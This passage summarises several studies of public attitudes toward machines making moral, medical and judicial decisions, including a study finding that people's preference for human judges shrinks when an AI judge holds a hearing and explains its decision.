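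People seem more reluctant to let a machine decide when the decision involves moral judgement. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) asked participants about machines that made moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, some of them matters of life and death. Participants generally preferred a human to decide, even when the machine's decision had turned out well. They objected less if the machine only gave advice.

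When Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) presented Dutch adults with specific decisions in health, justice and the media, participants often rated AI as highly as human experts, or higher. The same people worried about the risks of automated decisions in general. Answers therefore depend partly on whether people are asked about automation in general or about a particular case.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could understand. The preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thorough consideration than on dignity. If so, public resistance may weaken as programs improve, even if the philosophical argument from dignity remains as strong. These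 studies all asked about imagined or general cases, and most participants had never had a program make such a serious decision about their own lives.
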